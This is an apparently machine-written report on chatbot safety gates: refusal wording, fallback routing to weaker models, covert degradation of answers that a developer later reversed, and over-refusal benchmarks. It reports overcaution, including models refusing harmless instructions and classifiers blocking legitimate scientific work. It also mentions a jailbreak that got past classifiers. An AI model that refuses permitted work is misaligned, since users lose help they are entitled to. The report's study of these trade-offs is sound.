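The record describes the general message as telling users "they have failed a guardrail". But this gate checks the chatbot's answer, and an ordinary question can produce a bad answer, so users who see the message may think they did something wrong. "The answer I wrote didn't pass our checks" would be more accurate and would make it clear that asking again might help.

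### How users react to different styles

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate eight chatbot responses each. Participants saw a question, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone, and imagined asking it with a benign or malicious motive. They then read a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal and rated it on several seven-point scales.

The table shows the average difference from a full answer, in points. Full answers averaged 5.38 for helpfulness, 5.52 for satisfaction, 5.35 for transparency and 2.30 for frustration.

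| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.08 | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | −2.79 | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer | −1.42 | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Giving a reason made refusals seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful. Partial answers did best on every measure, with less than half the loss of a direct refusal.

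The partial answers in that study were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing. Participants still rated them as the most transparent of the four refusals, presumably because many didn't notice that they were refusals. So the study can't show how people would react to a partial answer that openly said what it had left out, which is the version an honest service would want to use.

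The participants' imagined motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall, but it changed how they valued a partial answer. They rated a partial answer 0.76 points less helpful than a full one when the motive was benign, and 2.08 points less helpful when it was malicious. This is encouraging for safety, since the missing details mattered more to participants who imagined a harmful purpose. But they were playing a role, and the questions were mild enough that the researchers could safely show them full answers.

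Explanations may also become less helpful the more often they are repeated. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 questions and answers. Some groups saw two refusals and others saw four, with or without a short reason. With two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

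In these cases the chatbot refused because it lacked reliable information, so users might react differently to safety refusals. The reasons it gave were also brief and formulaic, such as having found "conflicting information". A gate that shows a user the same sentence several times a day could have a similar problem, which better wording alone might not fix.

Nahar and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. An operator who chose refusal messages by satisfaction scores alone could end up with a chatbot that doesn't refuse when it should. Satisfaction is more useful for comparing messages that withhold the same information.

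Ratings in an experiment may not predict what people do in a real chat, so Kireyev used logs from 15 older models to estimate whether a refusal made users less likely to send another message. He compared conversations in which a model refused the first request with others in which the same model answered a very similar one. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset gave precise enough results. In seven of them, the likelihood of another message fell significantly after a refusal, by between 2.9 percentage points (for one GPT-4o dataset) and 17.4 (for the original GPT-4). The other six showed no clear effect.

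The estimates assume that no other difference between the similar prompts affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user sends another message. Sending another message is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, since some users retry in anger and others leave because they already have what they need. The logs cover refusals by the models themselves. A fixed message from a gate could have a larger effect because it may interrupt the conversation more abruptly.

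### Referrals to help

When a message suggests that someone is in danger, many services show a referral, such as a crisis line number. The referral can be the most useful thing on the screen, but it may also end the conversation. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who had come to rely on a chatbot for emotional support and then received a scripted line such as "I can't continue this conversation". Some experienced it as rejection, and one described having to "fight with AI to get empathy".

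These accounts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or whether it leads to further harm. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) examined such refusals by interviewing six users and ten mental health professionals. A sample that small is enough to find out what can go wrong in a conversation, but far too small to compare the effects of two messages. The recruits came from an earlier survey, and people who post about their experiences online are more likely to report bad ones.

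A service can refuse the dangerous part of a request, give a helpline number and continue to talk with the person about what has happened. This requires a generated message, because a fixed one can't refer to anything the person has said. The gate then has to check the generated message too.

### Training the model to give a safer answer

A gate that discards a whole draft also discards its acceptable parts. OpenAI tries to avoid this with "safe-completions" training, which teaches the model to write an answer that stays within the policy from the start. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI first used for GPT-5.

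Earlier training had taught models to answer fully or refuse, depending on the apparent intent of the request. OpenAI's o3 model gave complete instructions when a user asked in neutral technical language for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same details more bluntly. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the request was worded neutrally, but offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers.

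The new training scores each answer for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Suppose a full answer to the firework question has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and the answer with the supplier questions has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the last one. The helpfulness score counts good alternatives as well as direct answers, so a refusal with useful suggestions can earn a high reward. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so the training penalises serious violations more.

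OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completions and the other with refusals. Three to five people compared the two models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

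The gain in helpfulness is much clearer than the gain in safety. OpenAI's automatic graders rated the new model safer on "dual-use" requests, which could serve a good or bad purpose. The new model was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illegal activity, though its failures were probably less severe.

Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biological-risk prompts, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their training method, so the method may not account for the whole improvement.

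Zheng and colleagues had found earlier in 2025 that models rarely gave partial answers, and that the reward models used to train them often ranked partial answers last. Safe-completions training changes that incentive, but it has not made such answers common everywhere. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test with images as well as text, found that the GPT-5 family produced safe completions in an average of 7.9% of cases, the highest rate of any family tested.

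Giving less detail also doesn't reliably make an answer safe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. When a model answered an ambiguous request in general terms, a judge model often still rated the answer unsafe. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that task in detail were much less likely to be rated unsafe.

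For example, a general answer about how burglars get past window locks might contain no instructions but still reveal which locks are weakest. A detailed answer about choosing and fitting a better lock can avoid revealing this. OpenAI's policy explicitly allows broad overviews of criminal methods, such as those used by car thieves, so OpenAI may accept some of the answers that Uppaal and colleagues' judge classified as unsafe.

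The models were also more consistently safe on requests for plans and procedures than on requests for explanations or troubleshooting. This is another reason to doubt a replacement rule like Enmo's, which acts only on procedures. The models already handle those comparatively well, and the rule does not cover an explanation that reveals a weak point.

Only those who can train the model can use safe-completions training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a running model's refusals towards explanations and alternatives without changing whether it refuses. An operator who can do neither can still apply the lesson from OpenSafeIntent in a second attempt, by asking the model to help with a named safer task instead of asking it to be less specific. A gate is still useful after safe-completions training, since reviewers rated about one in ten of the new model's responses as unsafe.

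### Choosing a strategy at each turn

*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shapes each reply before writing it, without any training, using three calls to a language model. The first call assigns the conversation to one of six risk categories, describes the user's emotional state and writes a few relevant moral rules of thumb. The second plans a strategy, and the third writes the reply.

The opening strategy comes from a short list for each category. For serious illegal conduct, the options include a direct warning and an explanation of the legal consequences. For a moral dilemma, they include setting out the pros and cons and asking what the user values most. After the first turn, the model writes a new strategy for each reply, so it can respond differently if a user who began by boasting about a theft starts to sound frightened.

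In a comparison on 298 conversations, three people preferred replies from EthicMind running on GPT-4o in 70% of cases and replies from GPT-4o alone in 20%. Their preference for EthicMind was weaker when it ran on a small Llama model, at 53% to 40%. Automatic scores rose only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.90 overall for GPT-4o.

Planning a strategy seems to account for little of this. Deng and colleagues state that removing the planner caused the largest drop, but their overall scores show this for only one of three models. For GPT-4o, removing the planner lowered the score to 7.77, while removing the description of the user's emotions lowered it to 7.67. Recognising that someone is ashamed or frightened may matter more than choosing a named strategy.

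The test could not show whether a good reply changes what a person does next. The simulated users' messages were paraphrases of lines from existing conversations, so a simulated user planning a crime would follow roughly the same script however well the chatbot responded. Deng and colleagues scored tone, guidance, empathy and engagement, but did not measure how often replies gave harmful help.

EthicMind used about 1,570 tokens per turn with GPT-4o, nearly eight times as many as a single call. With the small Llama model, it also slightly lowered the average score for harmless conversations, from 7.59 to 7.33. Deng and colleagues suggest running the full process only when the risk is medium or high. The service would then need a check that uses little compute to identify those messages, and a frightened user whose message looked routine would get the ordinary reply.

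## Handing the request to another model

A service can also pass a blocked request to a different model. The gate withholds the first model's answer, and a fallback model with less dangerous abilities answers instead. If the gate blocked the request by mistake, the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

How much a user loses when a weaker model answers depends on the request. If the gate misclassifies a student's question about why antibiotics don't work on viruses as weapons research, the student loses little, because almost any recent model can explain it. A chemist who needs the best available model to design a drug loses much more.

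### When a fallback is worth having

The cost rule for thresholds needs two more quantities here. Let d be the loss when an acceptable request goes to the fallback model, and g the harm when the fallback model answers a prohibited one. Releasing the first model's answer and refusing cost the same as before, and handing the request over costs (1 − p) × d + p × g on average. Handing over is the cheapest of the three when

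$$\frac{d}{d+C_{FN}-g}<p<\frac{C_{FP}-d}{C_{FP}-d+g}$$

With the earlier penalties of 20 for a miss and 1 for a wrongful refusal, a d of 0.2 and a g of 2 give a band from about 0.011 to 0.29. Without a fallback, the gate would release everything up to 0.048 and refuse the rest. A fallback lets it fire on requests that are almost 99% likely to be harmless, because each mistake then carries a penalty of only 0.2.

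Above 0.29, a refusal is still better unless the fallback model has good safeguards of its own. If those safeguards reduce g to 0.1, the upper limit rises to 0.89.

A fallback is useless if the weaker model can do as much harm as the stronger one. When g is 20, handing the request over is never better than releasing the answer. A small model can write a racist insult or repeat someone's home address as well as a large one, so for such harms a gate should block or redact. Fallbacks suit harms that take unusual skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

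### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has more safeguards than Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model and which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. In its launch announcement, Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers would stop Fable from answering requests: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competitor). Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered those requests instead, and the user saw a notice each time.

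Anthropic made the biology classifier very broad, so most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus. The company had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted this to be enough, partly because its models had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy depends on this skill, and designing a dangerous virus might too.

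According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for individual users could differ widely. A novelist might never have seen a fallback, while a biologist probably saw one in most sessions. The rate also depends on what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one set of benchmark tests triggered a fallback on roughly 8% of its tasks.

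Complaints came quickly, including from inside the company. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic had expected this. Its head of product management said that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first, and that the company preferred to improve them after releasing the model.

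### The safeguard that users could not see

A fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", which is work on the most advanced language models, such as building systems to train them across many machines or designing specialised chips. Anthropic disclosed it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card, which reports the model's safety tests. Anthropic originally wrote that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but has since replaced that wording.

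When the classifier fired, Fable still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less useful. The card named three ways of doing this:

- changing the prompt before the model received it
- adding a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small number of parameters to change how the model responds

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

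The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons for restricting this work, which were separate from its reasons for hiding the restriction. Anthropic worried about speeding up AI development in general, and about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but that rule would do little to stop developers who were willing to break it.

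Anthropic gave its reasons for keeping the safeguard secret only when it ended the secrecy. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

Hiding the safeguard deprives attackers of useful feedback, but honest users need that feedback too. A researcher who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or use another tool, while one who gets a deliberately poor answer may spend a week on a bad design. In the cost rule, d could then be larger than the cost of a refusal, which defeats the purpose of having a fallback. Users also can't report a mistake they don't know about, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked that false positives were rare.

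Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secrecy "appalling" and the policy anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while the gap in power grew. Howard's objection would also apply to a visible restriction, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

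Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more generally that developers publish descriptions of how they train their models to behave, but a change made while a model is running can override that training. Forethought therefore wants companies to guarantee how their models will behave in use, and to take these guarantees as seriously as the published descriptions. A notice of every fallback would be a small guarantee of this kind, though users would still have to trust the company to show it.

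Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

### The safety margin

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

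Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. Several weaker models the company tested, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The fallback model could already do what the gate had failed to stop Fable from doing, so a perfect gate would have prevented little or no harm in this case.

Anthropic blocked such requests anyway because of what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to fire on some requests it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. A jailbreak that moves a request slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless or borderline material. An attacker needs a much better jailbreak to reach, say, a working chain of exploits.

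For Fable, Anthropic made this margin larger than in any earlier launch. A larger margin protects against more jailbreaks but also flags more ordinary work. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This inconvenienced programmers for little direct benefit, since weaker models could do the same tasks, although closing the gap may have made it harder for attackers to build on the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

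### The biology update

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company narrowed the broadest of its classifiers. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers.

Biology requests are hard to sort into safe and dangerous because legitimate work often involves dangerous material. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from snake venom components that make blood pressure collapse. A malicious user can present a dangerous task as research of this kind.

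Anthropic narrowed the classifier in stages. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then made new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

In tests across Anthropic's products, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the fallback model. If all the requests it now releases are harmless, at least 85% of the old fallbacks were unnecessary, which fits Anthropic's account that it deliberately made the first version broad. But some of those requests may be harmful ones that the new classifier misses. Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either version, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how much better the new one tells harmful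 requests from harmless ones.

Users should now get Fable's own answers when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology homework, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model. By August the fallback was Opus 5, a newer model than the one used at launch, so users also lost less when a request was wrongly flagged than they had in June. Anthropic still considered Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

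A classifier's false-positive rate depends partly on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic counts dual-use research as content the classifier is supposed to catch, so when the gate blocks a toxicologist's legitimate request, it is presumably working as designed, and the block would not count as a false positive. A classifier could have a very low error rate by this standard and still be useless to toxicologists.

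### Fallbacks on the current Fable models

The same arrangement now covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, biology, chemistry and frontier-development requests go to Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic warns that even people doing routine security work should expect frequent fallbacks.

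Some requests get no fallback. Anthropic blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning, whereas at launch it sent suspected distillation to Opus 4.8. Opus also has its own safeguards, so it may refuse a request handed to it.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. A request to summarize a long report could trigger a fallback because of one paragraph about a virus, even if the user never mentioned biology.

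After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the message that triggered the gate is still in the conversation and can trigger it again, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. One false positive can lower the quality of many later answers, including those on unrelated subjects. Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when a message triggers the gate, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

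### What a developer receives

Developers who send requests to Claude from their own software, through Anthropic's API, have to set up the fallback themselves. By default they get only a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal arrives with status code 200, which normally means that a web request has succeeded. Monitoring that looks only for errors will therefore miss these refusals. The field for the reason the model stopped contains the word "refusal", and the answer is empty if the gate fired before the model wrote anything.

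The response can also include a readable explanation and one of five categories:

| Category | What the request might involve | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware or exploits | No |
| bio | Dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Building competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Copying out the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

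The category and explanation are sometimes blank. According to a billing guide from Anthropic, a refusal written by the model itself, without a classifier, also carries the "refusal" label. Developers therefore need the category to tell which classifier, if any, blocked the request.

Under the rules Anthropic published in June, a refusal before any output was free. Anthropic now charges for these refusals in three categories to make attacking the safeguards at scale more expensive. It chose those three because it had measured few false positives in them as of September 2026, but an honest user whose request is wrongly refused in one of them now pays for it. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused request containing 100,000 tokens of documents costs $1, and the fallback model's answer costs extra.

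The simplest way to add a fallback is to set one parameter to "default". If a classifier then declines the request, Anthropic's servers retry it on the model Anthropic recommends for that category of request. Developers can instead name up to three models for the servers to try in order. The response identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another. Re-sending the request to the same model usually produces another refusal.

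If the classifier stops Fable partway through an answer that isn't being streamed, the service discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts from the beginning. If the developer is streaming the answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent. This is smoother for the reader, but it leaves Fable's partial answer on screen.

The service also records which model answered. For about an hour, it sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, which avoids paying for a refusal at every turn. As in the apps, an early false positive can then affect the rest of the conversation.

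The fallback can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. If the second model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit, the service returns the original refusal. When an AI agent starts other agents, the fallback setting doesn't carry over, so each of their requests needs its own. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two diverge.

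### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI began moving some ChatGPT conversations between models in September 2025 because several users had received replies that encouraged their delusions, and the company faced a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had talked with ChatGPT for months. The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to detect signs of acute distress and pass the conversation to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI considered these models safer and harder to manipulate.

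Fable's gate moves users to a model that can do less, whereas ChatGPT's router moved them to one that was supposed to be better at the task and take more care. A person in danger might benefit a great deal from that switch. False positives also have a different effect, since someone writing a sad scene for a novel might get a slower or more guarded reply from a model they had not chosen.

OpenAI did not announce each switch. Users noticed the change in late September, and some traced it to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. ChatGPT switched models temporarily, one message at a time, and would name the active model if the user asked. Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", and The Decoder noted that this is much wider than acute distress.

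Bellan (2025) reported mixed reactions to the router in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. One user's investigation, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, objected that OpenAI was silently intercepting prompts and rerouting them without consent. OpenAI had published its general plan weeks earlier, but users had no reason to ask which model was answering unless they already suspected a switch. A short label on the reply would have solved that problem, though it would have needed careful wording because it might have felt intrusive to someone who had just written about a death in the family.

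OpenAI soon changed the routing. On October 3, it updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update led to a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI explained in an October document that sensitive conversations would now go to GPT-5 Instant, which could reply faster, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. Once a fast model handled distress well enough, OpenAI had less reason to make upset people wait for a slow one. OpenAI has since released several newer models, and it is unclear how much of the 2025 arrangement remains in use.

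### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Fable's fallback appeared in early 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Classifiers looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that API logs show which model answered and that the command-line program notifies the user of the switch, with notices in other versions of the software to follow.

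At first, OpenAI's checks applied mostly to whole accounts. A programmer flagged by mistake could lose access to the stronger model for all their work until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases, partly because verification would not suit everyone.

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, API customers using its current cybersecurity models can temporarily lose access if their traffic passes certain thresholds of suspicious activity, and further requests return an error. The suspension can cover a whole organisation unless the developer has given each end user a separate identifier. Customers who need access back before a seven-day period ends can appeal. For an online service with thousands of users, a mistaken suspension could do far more damage than a weaker answer to one question.

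### Verified access

Both companies also offer to loosen the gate for users they have verified. OpenAI started its scheme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity online, and businesses could request access for a whole team. The scheme now has more than one level. Approval applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and the more specialised models require a separate application.

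Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for people whose defensive work triggers the safeguards on Opus. Security staff who pass verification get fewer refusals from the fallback model, but Fable's own restrictions stay in place. Anthropic's newer Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to certain Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

Verifying who is asking can fix mistakes that a better classifier can't, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send the same question about growing a pathogen. Knowing their identities gives the gate a basis for treating them differently.

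Verification helps only people who can prove a professional need. A hospital laboratory can do that easily, but a student, an amateur security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign institute may not be able to, and those who can't will still get the fallback model. Verification also moves some of the risk to the accounts, since anyone who steals a verified researcher's password gets the looser gate too.

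## Measuring wrongful blocks and missed harm

Testers measure a gate's false positives by running acceptable texts through it and counting the blocks, and its false negatives by running prohibited texts through it and counting the releases. The hard parts are choosing the texts and, when the test covers the whole chatbot, deciding which of its answers count as refusals.

### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

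*XSTest* (2023), a widely used test for over-refusal, has ten types of safe question. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. The developers made the 200 unsafe questions by changing as few words as possible in the safe ones, for example to ask how to kill a person. The unsafe questions are needed to identify a model that answers everything, since it would get a perfect score on the safe ones. However, the unsafe questions are too few and too plain to fully test for missed harm.

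*OR-Bench* (2024) applied the same idea on a larger scale, with 80,000 prompts for over-refusal, a hard subset of 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as the check. The refusal rate on such a set depends heavily on how its developers picked the prompts, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which set was used. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of prompts close to the boundary between what models answer and what they refuse. Every model family refused far more of these than of the OR-Bench prompts.

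*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions for a care robot and on a paired set of harmless ones. The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both recent at the time, refused far more, at 33.5% and 25.9%. Across the models, refusing harmless instructions was almost uncorrelated with obeying harmful ones, so avoiding one error did not require making more of the other.

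The measured over-refusal rate depends on how partial answers are scored. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) reports results on two over-refusal sets, FalseReject and XSTest. FalseReject counts a safe partial answer as a success, while XSTest counts a partial refusal as an error. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 harmless questions in full, answers 15 in part and refuses five. Its over-refusal rate is 5% under FalseReject's rule and 20% under XSTest's.

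*OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary" for this reason, although its own scoring counts indirect refusals as refusals. *DUAL-Bench* tries to correct for this by subtracting safe completions from the refusal rate. The meaning of "over-refusal" can also vary between tests. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test on cancer-treatment recommendations, counts a model as over-refusing when it fails to mark a partly supported recommendation as such, even if the model approved the recommendation outright.

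### Why easy sets flatter a gate

Tests for missed harm use collections of texts that people or models have labelled as harmful. Many of these texts are so blatant that almost any guard catches them. These F1 scores come from *HaloGuard 1.0*:

| Guard model | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 51.3 |
| WildGuard | 99.5 | 98.9 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 99.5 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
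| HaloGuard 1.0 4B | 100.0 | 99.2 | 84.5 |

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a guard can't produce a false positive on them, and a program that blocked every message would score 100. ToxicChat contains messages that people sent to a real chatbot, most of them harmless, and the guards' scores on it vary widely. Some of that variation comes from policy, since Qwen3Guard scores 82.8 in its loose mode. Averaging the three sets would still make Llama Guard 4 look far better than it would be in a chat service. The gate built on Jev also did much better on the blatant AdvBench prompts than on the unsafe XSTest ones.

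For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote a harder set of 1,100 medical queries that disguise the harm. The queries cover ten categories, such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and about 40% are framed as professional work, such as a toxicology report. The harmless comparison set is 1,000 questions from US medical licensing exams.

| Guard | Harmful queries blocked (of 1,100) | Harmless questions blocked (of 1,000) |
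|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 | 74 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 | 38 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 | 53 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 506 | 2 |

The figures are approximate because the paper's percentages and counts don't match for two of the guards. The contrast between OpenAI's service and the others is too large for the mismatch to matter. OpenAI's service hardly ever blocked an exam question, but it missed more than half of the harmful queries. One likely reason is that its categories cover subjects such as hate, violence and self-harm, and a question about drug interactions may fit none of them.

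Even a large and difficult set covers only the attacks its developers thought of, and determined users keep finding inputs that a gate misses.

### Chemistry questions and the overall average

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. An appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they also wrongly flagged harmless chemistry questions from two tests for AI models: 1.50% of those in MMLU, which are mostly at school and college level, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which specialists wrote to be difficult for anyone outside the field.

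Errors this common among specialists can go unnoticed in an overall average. If one request in 1,000 were as technical as a GPQA question, flagging 26% of those requests would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. The operator would not notice from that rate that a research chemist was losing about one question in four.

Results for real conversations about chemistry fell between those for the two exams. Of 1,000 such conversations, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added on general traffic. The team selected these conversations by subject and did not check each one for harm, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

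Anthropic's explanation is that the classifier may not understand the field well enough to judge complex technical text. If it can't follow a question about a synthesis route, it may judge the question mostly by its vocabulary. The team compared classifiers of different sizes, holding robustness to jailbreaks at 20%, and the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions. It concluded that the errors mostly reflect limited capability, which larger classifiers can overcome. However, 20% robustness seems far too low for a deployed gate, and size could help less at a stricter threshold.

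Later evidence mostly concerns the overall rate of wrongful blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a low rate for Anthropic's newer system, but its main text gives no new figure for GPQA chemistry. It does report that the activation probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The final system relies heavily on that probe, so scientists may have benefited less than other users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, which suggests that wrongful blocks of scientific requests were still hard to avoid in mid-2026.

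*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of models on military questions, found a similar concentration of errors. Models refused fewer than 2% of the questions, but they tended to refuse those with the most serious consequences, such as when soldiers may open fire or how to treat detainees. This pattern is based on few cases, because no model refused more than nine questions.

### Speakers of other languages

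HaloGuard produces frequent false positives in South and Southeast Asian languages, and guards also miss more harm in some of those languages. *SEALGuard* (2025) tested three guards on 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and the guards caught a smaller share in the Asian languages than in English. Speakers of a language that a guard handles badly can therefore get more wrongful blocks and less protection.

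When a guard flags more answers, it can be hard to tell whether the chatbot or the guard is at fault. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), a guard flagged more of a small multilingual model's answers after researchers retrained the model on harmless data. The increase was largest in Korean, although the training data contained no Korean. The model may have become less safe in Korean, or the guard may be less accurate in that language. Three other automated judges did not reach the level of agreement the researchers required for Korean, so the question remained open. The researchers advise having a native speaker read a sample of answers, without knowing which model wrote them, before trusting such a result.

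Translation adds another source of error, because an English question that sounds dangerous may sound ordinary in Turkish. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation by writing test items directly in 13 language settings. The researchers extracted rules from 17 official AI documents in their original languages, then generated matched safe and unsafe queries for each rule. People who spoke the languages agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. A guard that disagreed with a tenth of the labels could therefore be right in many of those cases.

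### People writing about identity

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, ran about 567,000 labelled texts through five moderation systems. They compared the false-positive rate for acceptable texts about each group i with the rate for all acceptable texts:

$$\text{suppression}_i=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}_i}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

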